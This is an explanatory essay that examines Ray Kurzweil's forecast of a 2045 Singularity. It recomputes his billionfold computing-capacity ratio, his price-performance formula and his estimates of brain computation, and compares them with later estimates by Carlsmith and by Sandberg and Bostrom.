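# Kurzweil's 2045 Singularity: the claim that machine intelligence will exceed all human intelligence a billionfold

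## What is the claim about 2045?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, has argued since his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1989), that machines will greatly exceed human intelligence before the middle of the twenty-first century. He calls the turning point the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that it would come in 2045, when he expected the world to produce a billion times as much computing capacity as all human brains have together.

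Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. On the cover of *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), his publisher credits him with inventions in text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis, and lists his position at Google as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. He also holds the US National Medal of Technology and Innovation. The publisher says dozens of his long-range predictions have come true, but this count warrants some skepticism because the publisher is promoting its own author.

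### The wording

In chapter 3 of his 2005 book, where he sets a date for the Singularity, Kurzweil writes that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". A little earlier he writes "about" one billion, and estimates that the year's output will cost around a trillion dollars. He says he chose 2045 because of the size of this increase. He expects the machine capacity produced each year to roughly equal humanity's in the early 2030s, but he does not consider that the Singularity because matching human intelligence is not yet a profound expansion of it.

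In Kurzweil's sentence, "created in that year" refers to the computing capacity that manufacturers add in twelve months, not to all the machines then running. "Today" means 2005, so he is comparing the machines of 2045 with the people of 2005, whatever people may be able to do by then. He calculates "all human intelligence" by multiplying ten billion people by an estimate of the computing that one brain does.

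By "more powerful", Kurzweil means greater computing capacity. He has a rate of calculation for each side of the comparison, and the billion is the ratio between them, so he needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about intelligence. In the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he concedes that neither brain size nor computer capacity alone determines intelligence, and he calls them "enabling factors". He leaves that qualification out when he states the billionfold figure.

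### The units

Kurzweil measures computing capacity in calculations per second (cps), but he uses the term broadly and does not define what counts as one calculation. In chapter 3 he credits an ordinary one-kilogram rock with about 10^42 cps because the electrons in it keep changing state, though he grants that the rock does no useful work. That is ten thousand trillion times his figure for all human brains, which suggests that a cps count means little unless we know what the calculations are and whether anything organises them for a purpose. Engineers today mostly use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which count arithmetic on numbers in a particular format. There is no exact conversion between the two units.

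Numbers this large are written as powers of ten, so 10^16 is a one followed by sixteen zeros. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting. Ten billion people (10^10) at 10^16 cps each therefore give Kurzweil's total for humanity, 10^26 cps. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, called an order of magnitude. A billion is 10^9, so a billionfold gap is nine orders of magnitude. A quantity that doubles every year grows by that much in thirty years, since thirty doublings multiply it by slightly more than a billion.

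Price-performance is the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil usually gives it as cps per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He explained the choice in Kurzweil (2001), *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay in which he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit ever more transistors onto a chip, captures one source of progress. Speed per unit of cost also captures improvements in the design of the computer around the chip, such as parallel processing and memory caching, and it extends back to machines that had no transistors. The measure has one limit that matters for 2045. It tells us what $1,000 buys and nothing about how many times the world will spend $1,000, so a forecast of total capacity needs a second forecast, of spending. (In his 2024 book Kurzweil plots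 computing per single dollar, and one has to multiply those figures by a thousand before setting them beside the older ones.)

Nonbiological intelligence is Kurzweil's term for intelligence that runs on machines, whether in free-standing AI systems or in devices connected to human brains. He expects people to make these connections first through implants and later through billions of microscopic robots in the capillaries, and he counts the added capacity as a nonbiological portion of human intelligence. In *The Six Epochs* he treats the biological portion as effectively fixed, while the machine portion at least doubles each year, and he concludes that the machine portion must eventually predominate. He is therefore not forecasting a contest between humanity and its computers, and he insists that the civilisation of the 2040s will still be human. That is open to doubt, but the billionfold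 ratio does not depend on it, because the total amount of machine intelligence is the same whoever owns the machines and whether or not they are inside people's heads.

### Two meanings of "Singularity"

Kurzweil opens *The Six Epochs* by defining the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The definition includes no quantity. In 2001 he had called the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history". By 2005 he had softened this a little, saying that the changes will appear to rupture history to people who have not enhanced their brains.

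Kurzweil borrows the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it is a point at which a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero, and from physics, where it is the infinitely dense point at the centre of a black hole. "I use the term as a metaphor", he writes in the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer*, and he adds that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He does not predict that anything will become infinite in 2045, as a quantity proportional to 1/(2045 − t) would, where t is the year. He had made the same point in 2001 and again in 2005, when he wrote that growth rates would stay finite though extraordinarily large. Even the "double exponential" growth that he sees in computing, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, gives a finite value for every year. He takes from physics the idea of an event horizon, a boundary past which an outside observer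 cannot see. He thinks people with present-day minds cannot fully comprehend what lies beyond the change, but he expects them to adapt as it happens, because their minds will be improving too.

If nothing becomes infinite, the speed of change cannot by itself determine a year for the Singularity. Kurzweil estimates that the rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. But he names no rate at which the Singularity begins, and it is hard to see how he could get one from the curve. An exponential has no "knee", the place where he says growth turns from barely noticeable to explosive. It multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph. If the same curve is extended further on a taller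 axis, the knee moves to a later date.

To set a date, Kurzweil therefore has to bring in a threshold from outside, and he does so in chapter 3, where he describes the Singularity as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". If one is willing to measure capability in calculations per second (cps), its expansion has a size, and one can ask in which year a trend will reach that size. The billionfold figure applies only to this meaning of the Singularity. Life could change irreversibly, in the sense of chapter 1, well before machine capacity reached a billion times the human total, some time after, or for reasons that have little to do with computing. Kurzweil evidently expects the irreversible change and the expansion to arrive together, a substantive prediction that he does not argue for separately when he sets the date.

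In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to 2045 and still predicts an expansion of intelligence. He defines the Singularity as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them, a different multiple from the one he gave in 2005.

### Good and Vinge

Other writers had described a runaway of machine intelligence before Kurzweil, and he quotes two of them in his first chapter. Irving John Good was a British statistician. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that Kurzweil dates to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is among those activities. Such a machine could therefore design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He did think about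 hardware. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he supposed that computers would attain a speed advantage of perhaps a million over the brain, and he judged that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to do a great many things in parallel. This is a guess about how to build the machine, though, and his definition has no place for a quantity of computation. (He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.)

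Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, did much to popularize the term Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater than human intelligence. He named four ways this might happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users could become so together, links between people and computers could grow close enough to make the users superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain directly. Based on the steady progress of hardware, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" and said that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

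Vinge described a future with very powerful computers in which nothing ever "wakes up", perhaps because single neurons do far more computing than most researchers suppose, or because designers fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Whether such a world could cross Kurzweil's threshold depends on how far the hardware got before progress stalled, but the definitions allow it. If manufacturers produced 10^35 cps in a year, a billion times Kurzweil's total for humanity, and nothing woke up, Vinge would still say that there had been no Singularity. Good's and Vinge's definitions could also be met without crossing Kurzweil's threshold. A single machine that outthought everyone would meet Good's even if it used a tiny fraction of the world's computing, and a drug or genetic change that made people superhumanly clever would meet Vinge's with no increase in machine capacity.

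Vinge and Kurzweil also differ over what "more intelligent" means. Vinge separated weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and work a million times faster, and he says that an hour of their time would bring a century of progress. Speed alone accounts for the century, since a million hours is about 114 years. The millionfold gain in intelligence adds nothing to the estimate, presumably because nobody knows what to multiply by it. A total in cps doesn't capture a better kind of mind either, since running the same calculations faster or on more machines raises it.

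Kurzweil accepts the feedback loop that Good and Vinge described. His first chapter describes machines that improve their own designs in a cycle too fast for unaided people to follow. But he derives the 2045 date from the falling price of computing and a level of annual spending, not from that loop. He separately forecasts that AI will reach human level by 2029, which he would test by whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He made that forecast in 1999 and, according to 이 (2026), *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, a report in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, repeated it at a San Francisco conference in April 2026.

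## How does Kurzweil get from a thousand dollars to one billion?

Kurzweil calculates the billionfold figure in a few paragraphs of chapter 3, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". He forecasts how much computing $1,000 will buy, multiplies that by the world's yearly spending on computing in thousands of dollars, and divides by 10^26 cps, his total for ten billion human brains at 10^16 cps each. He does this calculation once for the early 2030s and again for the mid-2040s.

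### The two sums

Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second (cps) in the early 2030s. He thinks the figure will probably be closer to 10^20 if buyers also use other people's idle computers and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed to do one kind of calculation cheaply. He estimates that the world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, and he expects that to rise, "conservatively", to $1 trillion by 2030.

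A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000. If $1,000 buys 10^17 cps, a trillion dollars a year buys 10^26 cps of new machines. If $1,000 buys 10^20 cps, the yearly total is 10^29 cps. Kurzweil calls this range roughly equal to the capacity of all living people. The lower end equals his estimate of that capacity, but the upper end is a thousand times larger.

The upper end also mistakenly includes capacity borrowed from idle computers. Earlier in the chapter, Kurzweil says that ASICs could improve price-performance a thousandfold on very repetitive calculations, which is enough by itself to turn 10^17 into 10^20. He says that idle computers on the Internet could supply another factor of a hundred or a thousand. But he is estimating how much capacity the world produces in a year, and borrowing an idle computer gives someone more calculation for their $1,000 without causing anyone to build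 another machine. The ASICs can stay in the estimate if the work is repetitive enough to suit them.

He next argues that machines with the same capacity as humanity would be more powerful than humanity, because they would combine human pattern recognition with accurate memory and the ability to copy skills from one machine to another. They would also always run at peak capacity, while people use their 10^26 cps poorly. He attaches no number to these advantages, so they don't affect the billion. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies how AI may develop, rebuilt the argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and objected that a machine with some advantages over people need not be more powerful overall. It also noted that the calculation leaves out software, although Kurzweil says elsewhere in the book that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expects the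 software for human-level intelligence by around 2030, about a decade after the hardware, so he takes it for granted in the second sum.

Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s and assumes that the world will still spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation. In an endnote, he multiplies 10^26 cps by the billion lots of $1,000 in a trillion dollars to get 10^35 cps a year. He then divides by 10^26 cps, his estimate for all human brains, to get 10^9, or one billion.

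Kurzweil's ratio is the computing that $1,000 buys, measured as a multiple of the capacity of all human brains, times the number of times the world spends $1,000 on computing in a year. In his mid-2040s scenario the first factor is exactly one, and spending of $1 trillion a year makes the second one billion. At that level of spending, the billionfold ratio is therefore reached in the year when $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains have. Elsewhere in the book, however, Kurzweil puts that year later than 2045.

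All nine orders of magnitude come from spending. A rise from $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion in 2030 is growth of about 9.6 per cent a year. At that rate, the world would spend about $4 trillion in 2045, so Kurzweil's assumption that spending stays at $1 trillion is conservative by comparison. However, in the appendix to the same book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he puts the resources available for computation at "already about one trillion dollars per year", ten times the $100 billion he gives in chapter 3. He may have meant the revenue of the whole computer industry in one place and purchases of computing hardware in the other, but he doesn't say so. If the appendix is right, he is forecasting no growth in spending between 2005 and 2045.

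### The formula in the appendix

Kurzweil does not show in chapter 3 how he gets from 10^17 cps in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s. He gives an equation for the price of computing only in the appendix, where he builds it from a simple model in which advances in technology speed up further advances.

Let V be computing power per unit of cost, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, so V = c1W. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c2V. Together these give W = W0 e^(c1c2t), which is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. He then lets the resources that people devote to computing grow exponentially as well, N = c3 e^(c4t), and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V. The solution becomes

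W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4) e^(c4t)],

which is the "double exponential" he sees in computing, with one exponential inside the exponent of another.

He then offers a formula of this shape and reports that it matches the data for twentieth-century calculators and computers, though he gives no measure of how closely. With S for cps per $1,000, it is

log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

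The left-hand side is S expressed as a power of ten, so a value of 16 means that $1,000 buys 10^16 cps. For 1900 the bracket is raised to the power zero, which makes it 1, and the formula gives 6 − 11 = −5. In that year $1,000 bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 the bracket is raised to the power one, giving 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The first term multiplies by 3.4 every century, or grows by about 1.2 per cent a year. In simple exponential growth log10 S would rise by the same amount each year, but here the yearly rise gets larger. The formula gives a doubling time of about three years in 1925, a little over two in 1950 and slightly more than one in 2005, which agrees well with the three years, two years and one year that Kurzweil quotes.

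The model gives the formula only its shape. In the model, the inner exponential grows at the same rate as spending on computing, because both contain c4, so the fitted formula would need spending to grow by 1.2 per cent a year. But Kurzweil's own figures in chapter 3 have it growing by 9.6 per cent, and he reports in chapter 2 that the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18 per cent a year from 1958 to 2002. The equation is therefore a curve fitted to past prices. The model offers a reason to expect such a curve to bend upwards, but it doesn't determine how sharply, and a forecast for the 2040s depends on that.

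Kurzweil uses the formula to predict that $1,000 will buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023, that one cent will buy it around 2037, and that $1,000 will buy the capacity of the whole human race around 2049. All three dates agree with the equation. The table also includes 2026 and 2045, which he does not work out, and the doubling time in each year. Its last column gives the capacity of a trillion dollars' worth of machines, as a multiple of 10^26 cps.

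| Year | log10 S | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time | Kurzweil's milestone | A year's output, in multiples of the all-human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16.03 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 10.9 months | One brain for $1,000 | 0.1 |
| 2026 | 17.04 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months | | 1.1 |
| 2037 | 21.08 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9.2 months | One brain for one cent | 12,000 |
| 2045 | 24.38 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8.3 months | | 24 million |
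| 2049 | 26.16 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7.9 months | All human brains for $1,000 | 1.4 billion |

(The 2037 entry matches because $1,000 is 100,000 cents, so 10^16 cps for a cent is 10^21 cps for $1,000.)

Kurzweil's formula, with the $1 trillion a year he assumes is spent on computing, gives about 24 million times the human total in 2045, roughly a fortieth of a billion. Reaching a billion that year would take about $41 trillion. If spending grew to $4 trillion, in line with his earlier trend, the ratio would be only about 96 million. If spending stayed at $1 trillion, the ratio would reach a billion late in 2048, a little over three and a half years after his date.

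An error of less than four years is small for a forecast made forty years ahead, and Kurzweil could have written "the late 2040s" without changing anything else in the book. But he says he chose 2045 because of the billionfold figure, and his own formula does not produce that figure for 2045. When growth is this fast, a small error in the date means a large error in the multiple for any particular year.

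### A missing caveat

Kurzweil had published the same formula in a 2001 essay, in spreadsheet notation and with a note that he left out of the 2005 appendix. In the note, he says that the figures for 2000 and beyond assume calculations that simulate connections between neurons. He expected these to be at least a hundred times cheaper than an ordinary processor's general-purpose calculations, particularly on partly analog electronics, and eventually to dominate computing.

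The hundredfold saving has a visible effect on the numbers. In a note to chapter 2 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil puts the price-performance of the day at about 2,000 MIPS per $1,000. MIPS means millions of instructions per second, and he treats an instruction as near enough to a calculation, so this is 2 × 10^9 cps. The formula gives 2.7 × 10^10 for 2004, thirteen times as much. A reader of the appendix alone would take the formula to describe the computers in the shops, and it was already well above them when the book came out. (How prices moved afterwards is a separate matter.)

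Without the hundredfold saving, the ratio for 2045 falls from 24 million to about 240,000, and it does not reach a billion until about 2053. This calculation isn't necessarily fairer, because if most machines in 2045 run cheap neural-network arithmetic, it is reasonable to count that arithmetic at its own price. But then cps measures a different kind of calculation after 2000 than it did before, and the smooth curve from 1900 to 2049 joins the two.

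### Dates that do not agree

The book gives different dates for the same milestones. When Kurzweil sets the date of the Singularity, he says that $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s, but in the appendix he says around 2049. Elsewhere in chapter 3 he writes that by 2050 a thousand dollars of computing "will exceed the processing power of all human brains on Earth". The 2049 and 2050 dates are compatible, since the formula gives about 4 × 10^26 cps for 2050. The mid-2040s date, on which the Singularity depends, doesn't fit the other two.

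The later dates came first. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 of computing would equal all human brains by 2050, and he gave 2049 for the appendix milestone. He then credited a brain with 2 × 10^16 cps and humanity with 2 × 10^26. He halved both figures for the 2005 book but kept the dates. This was reasonable because, at the growth rates of the late 2040s, halving the target brings the date forward by only about eight months. He therefore did not arrive at the mid-2040s date by moving it forward when he lowered the human total.

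His figures for the early 2030s also conflict. In chapter 3 he forecasts that by 2030 it will take "a village of human brains (around one thousand)" to match $1,000 of computing. At 10^16 cps per brain, that is 10^19 cps. A few pages later, when he sets the date, he says that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, a hundred times less. The thousand-brain figure seems to have a different starting point. Kurzweil had just concluded that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of hardware by around 2020, and ten annual doublings multiply that by about a thousand. His formula gives 2.8 × 10^18 cps for 2030, between the two figures, and passes 10^17 at the end of 2025. By that formula, with a trillion dollars a year spent on computing, machine output would match humanity's in about 2026 rather than the early 2030s.

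Kurzweil gives three dates for the first milestone, when $1,000 buys 10^16 cps. He gets 2025 from a chart, around 2020 by counting ASICs and idle computers, and 2023 in the appendix. These differences are minor, and he presents all of these figures as estimates to the nearest power of ten. The conflict over the early 2030s matters more, because it affects how fast computing must improve afterwards.

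If "the early 2030s" means 2032, price-performance would have to multiply by almost five every year, doubling about every five months, to go from 10^17 cps that year to 10^26 in 2045. Under the formula, it multiplies by between 2.3 and 2.7 a year over that period. Starting from 10^20 instead, the required growth is a factor of 2.9 a year, close to the formula's rate. So the mid-2040s figure is plausible, on Kurzweil's own terms, only if the higher estimate for the early 2030s is right. But in that case the world's annual output is already a thousand times humanity's capacity in the early 2030s, and the years of rough equality he describes, which depend on the low estimate, would have ended before then.

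If the formula describes general-purpose machines, and ASICs add a further thousandfold in the 2040s, output passes a billion times the human total late in 2041. Without the ASICs it does so late in 2048, and 2045 lies almost exactly between the two. Kurzweil gives a range for the early 2030s but a single figure for the mid-2040s, so 2045 may be his midpoint between two such estimates. Nothing in the passage confirms this, and the 2001 caveat counts against it. If the formula already assumes cheap specialised arithmetic, a further thousandfold for specialised chips would count much of the same saving twice.

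### A year's output and all the machines

The billion sets a flow, one year's production of machines, against a stock, the capacity of everyone alive, including people born decades earlier. AI Impacts objects that his conclusion about machine and human intelligence needs stocks on both sides, and adds that the two are probably fairly similar in practice if hardware lasts a few years. (The group also asks why the threshold should be a billion at all.)

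The objection is correct, but counting older machines makes little difference to the total. Near 2045 the formula has price-performance multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so with constant spending, each year's output is 2.7 times the previous year's. If machines last five years, the stock consists of this year's output plus 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02 times that amount from the four previous years, most recent first. That adds up to about 1.6 times this year's output. Even if machines never wore out, the total would barely rise, because the older ones have so little capacity by comparison. In general, if output multiplies by g each year, the whole stock can never exceed g/(g − 1) times the latest year's output, or twice that output when it doubles annually.

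The correction raises a billionfold to about 1.6 billionfold and the 2045 figure from 24 million to about 38 million. It brings the billionfold crossing forward by about five months. Counting only new machines understates the machine side, so the mistake works against Kurzweil's claim. The correction would matter more if progress were slower. If output grew by 40 per cent a year and machines lasted five years, the machines in use would total 2.8 times a year's output, and with no growth they would total five times. Even a factor of five is less than one order of magnitude, and the comparison spans nine.

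AI Impacts mentions a third quantity that Kurzweil might have used, the computation that machines actually perform in the year. He says in chapter 3 that at least 99 per cent of the capacity of the computers on the Internet in 2005 lay unused. If the machines of 2045 were equally idle, a billion times the capacity would do only ten million times the work of ten billion brains running at full capacity. He expects future machine intelligence to run at its peak all the time, which would solve this problem, but he gives no argument for it in the passage. He also says that people use their own capacity poorly but doesn't estimate how poorly, so the book gives no way to compare the work that machines and people actually do.

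## Where do the figures for one brain and for all human brains come from?

Kurzweil calculates the total for humanity by multiplying 10^16 cps per brain by a population rounded to ten billion. The per-brain figure is his estimate of how much computing a machine would need to do what one brain does. In chapter 3, he bases it on models of three small pieces of the nervous system.

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing capacity with a method he calls functional simulation. An engineer works out what a region of the brain does, writes a program that does the job as well as the region does, and counts the program's calculations per second. The program doesn't have to copy each neuron (nerve cell) or each synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another). Kurzweil then estimates what share of the brain the region makes up and scales the count to the whole brain, aiming only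 for the nearest power of ten.

### The retina, the ear and the cerebellum

The retina estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. About a fifth of the retina's depth processes the image, picking out edges and movement in roughly a million small patches. Moravec estimates that it makes ten million such detections a second, or ten per patch. From decades of writing vision programs for robots, he estimates that a computer needs about 100 instructions to make one detection as well as the retina does. That gives 10^9 instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the processing layer, which weighs about 0.02 grams, so scaling by weight gives 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second for the brain. Kurzweil rounds this to 10^14.

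This assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. The retina repeats one fairly simple job a million times, and the calculation doesn't show whether the tissue people use to plan or speak needs ten times as much computing per gram, or a tenth. The retina's 0.02 grams also covers only neurons, while the brain's weight includes supporting cells and everything else, and this mismatch makes the estimate too high.

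Lloyd Watts, an engineer who founded a company to apply models of hearing to sound processing, supplied the second figure. His software separates the speakers in an audio conference by locating each voice. One cue is that a sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. Watts estimates that a computer needs 10^11 cps to locate sounds as well as a person does. Kurzweil says the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so he multiplies by a thousand and again gets 10^14 cps for the whole brain.

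Here he scales by the number of neurons instead of by weight, so he assumes that neurons elsewhere need as much computing as these do. He also assumes that these neurons do only what Watts's program does. If they do more, the estimate is too low. It could also be too high, because he says these neurons make up "at least" a certain share of the brain's total, and a share of 1 per cent would bring the estimate down to 10^13.

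Kurzweil uses a University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. Simulating a region of 10^4 neurons took about 10^8 cps, or 10^4 cps per neuron. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 cps. Kurzweil points out in his 2024 book that people have more neurons in the cerebellum than in the neocortex, the outer layer that does most of the higher-order thinking, so this time the sample represents a large part of the brain. But the cerebellum repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times, and the estimate assumes that a neuron in the neocortex takes no more computation to simulate than one in the cerebellum.

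The three estimates are easier to compare as calculations per second (cps) per neuron. If a brain has 10^11 neurons, the retina estimate comes to about 750 cps per neuron, Watts's to 1,000 and the Texas one to 10,000. Kurzweil takes this rough agreement as corroboration. It is some evidence, but all three models deal with sensory signals or movement, and engineers could model those regions early partly because their functions were clear. If the rest of the brain does more computing per neuron, all three estimates are too low, and they would still roughly agree.

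Joseph Carlsmith raises similar doubts in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He gives this kind of estimate less weight than estimates based on the brain's own mechanisms. He isn't sure how much computing it would take to replicate the modelled functions fully, and he thinks the retina may differ too much from the rest of the brain to stand in for it. He adds that researchers don't know what task most neural circuits outside the sensory and motor systems perform, so they can't say what program would replace them. Some estimates from newer deep neural network models of retinal neurons are also higher, though he treats these as even weaker evidence.

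### Rounding up to 10^16

Kurzweil's three estimates run from 10^14 to 10^15, but he uses 10^16 for the rest of the book. He calls this "more conservative" because the reverse engineering of the brain is at an early stage. The extra factor of ten to a hundred is a safety margin with no calculation behind it. The higher figure is conservative for both of his uses, because it delays the date when machines match a brain and reduces the multiple by which the machines of 2045 exceed humanity.

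The margin also explains part of the mismatch between his date and his formula for the price of computing. With a trillion dollars of spending, the formula gives an output of 2.4 × 10^33 cps in 2045. That is a billion times the human total if each of ten billion brains does 2.4 × 10^14 cps, which is inside the range that the three models gave him. Had he not rounded up, his own formula would have produced the billion in the year he chose. (Nothing in the book suggests that he did the calculation this way.)

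A second calculation gives about the same number. Kurzweil estimates that a neuron has about 1,000 connections, so 10^11 neurons have 10^14 connections. A connection needs about five milliseconds to reset after passing on a signal, so it can handle at most 200 signals a second, and the brain can handle at most 2 × 10^16. If a machine needed one calculation for each signal, a brain would be equivalent to 2 × 10^16 cps. Kurzweil used this figure in a talk, *The Singularity*, before halving it for the 2005 book. In the book, he uses the multiplication for a different purpose.

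### Simulating every connection

Kurzweil thinks that functional simulation is enough to recreate human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. Copying a particular person, with their memories and character, may take more computation, because the copy might have to reproduce the behaviour of individual neurons and their parts. For such a copy, he rounds the number of signals passing through connections to 10^16 a second and allows 1,000 calculations for each, to cover nonlinear effects inside a neuron, where the response to two signals together is not the sum of the responses to each. The result is 10^19 cps. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he reaches the same figure by assuming 100 signals a second per connection.

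Kurzweil calls 10^19 an upper bound, with some justification. He assumes that all connections work at once, at the fastest rate the reset time allows. He also describes 1,000 calculations per signal as a reasonable upper bound, drawn from reviews of detailed neuron models, and says that most simulations use considerably fewer. But the bound holds only if such models include everything that matters. A researcher who thinks that the chemistry inside the cell matters too would want more calculations for each signal, and might not think signals are the right thing to count.

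Near the end of the book, Kurzweil says human brains are limited to between 10^16 and 10^19 cps. He uses only the lower figure in the billionfold calculation. That is consistent with his view that functional simulation captures intelligence, but it makes the billionfold figure depend on that view. At 10^19 cps per brain, the same machines would have a million times humanity's capacity.

### What later estimates count

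In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing needed to run a working copy of a human brain at several levels of detail. Such a copy is closer to Kurzweil's copy of a particular person than to his functional simulation. According to AI Impacts (2015), the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought three of these levels were the most plausible, with estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

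The 10^18 level is for simulating a spiking neural network, in which neurons send one another brief electrical pulses. The 10^22 level is for simulating electrophysiology, the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and the 10^25 level is for simulating the metabolome, the small molecules involved in the cell's chemistry. Kurzweil's 10^19 is ten times the first figure but a thousandth of the second, so it is an upper bound only if the finer detail doesn't affect how the brain works.

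Carlsmith took up a question closer to Kurzweil's. He asked how much computing would be enough for a machine to perform the brain's cognitive tasks, whether or not the machine worked as a brain does, and consulted more than thirty experts. He considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's own mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He finds results from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.
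- The functional method scales up from a region that artificial systems can already imitate, as Kurzweil did.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of information to cap the figure.
- The communication method takes the rate at which signals travel around the brain as evidence of its computing power. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and has not vetted the results.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. These are his personal estimates. He is a philosopher by training, says neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and warns that the experts he consulted may have favoured lower figures than the field as a whole.

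The limit method is a useful check on the larger numbers. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules at around body temperature (the Landauer limit), so a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful calculation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more calculations than that. Carlsmith doesn't regard the method as airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed bounds of this kind. The metabolome figure of 10^25 is more than a thousand times higher. It could still be right for simulating the brain's chemistry, because a computer has to calculate what molecules do by themselves, but it seems too high for the brain's own computing.

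Others have used comparisons like Kurzweil's and reached similar figures. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites Drexler, an engineer who compared AI tasks with the neural tasks they resemble and concluded that a machine of about 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. The same page lists estimates of up to 10^28 FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not vetted them and thought some did not look credible even at first glance.

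Kurzweil's 10^16 cps is a fairly good estimate of how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does. It lies within Carlsmith's plausible range and is ten times the figure that Carlsmith thinks is probably sufficient. The high estimates are mostly for copying the brain's internal workings. But this doesn't settle which number belongs in the denominator of the billionfold ratio. Carlsmith stresses that a sufficient amount of computing is neither the minimum a machine would need nor a measure of what the brain is uniquely "equivalent" to. If programmers found a way to do everything a brain does with 10^13 cps, Kurzweil's method would give a total for humanity a thousand times lower, even though human brains hadn't changed.

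Nobody has directly tested any of these figures. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He also describes a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. The chip was far simpler than a brain, people already understood it completely, and the researchers could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods failed to reveal how it processed information. Carlsmith found that experts tend to rely on default assumptions. Some start with simple models of neurons and ask for reasons to add detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for reasons to leave anything out. The second group arrives at much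 larger numbers, and the experiments so far can't show which group is right.

Powerful hardware alone can't test these estimates either. When Kurzweil was writing, IBM was building Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer he expected to reach 3.6 × 10^14 cps, more than the whole-brain estimates based on the retina and sound localisation. No one had a program that would make it think like a person, so it could not show whether 10^14 cps was enough.

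### Running a brain, training one and storing one

All of these estimates concern the computing needed to run a mind that already exists. Carlsmith points out that a machine-learning system also needs computing for training, the process by which it learns its abilities from data. One image-recognition network he cites uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A machine with 10^16 cps might therefore be enough to run a human-level program but far too small to train one. Kurzweil allows an extra decade for software but doesn't work out how much computing its development would take.

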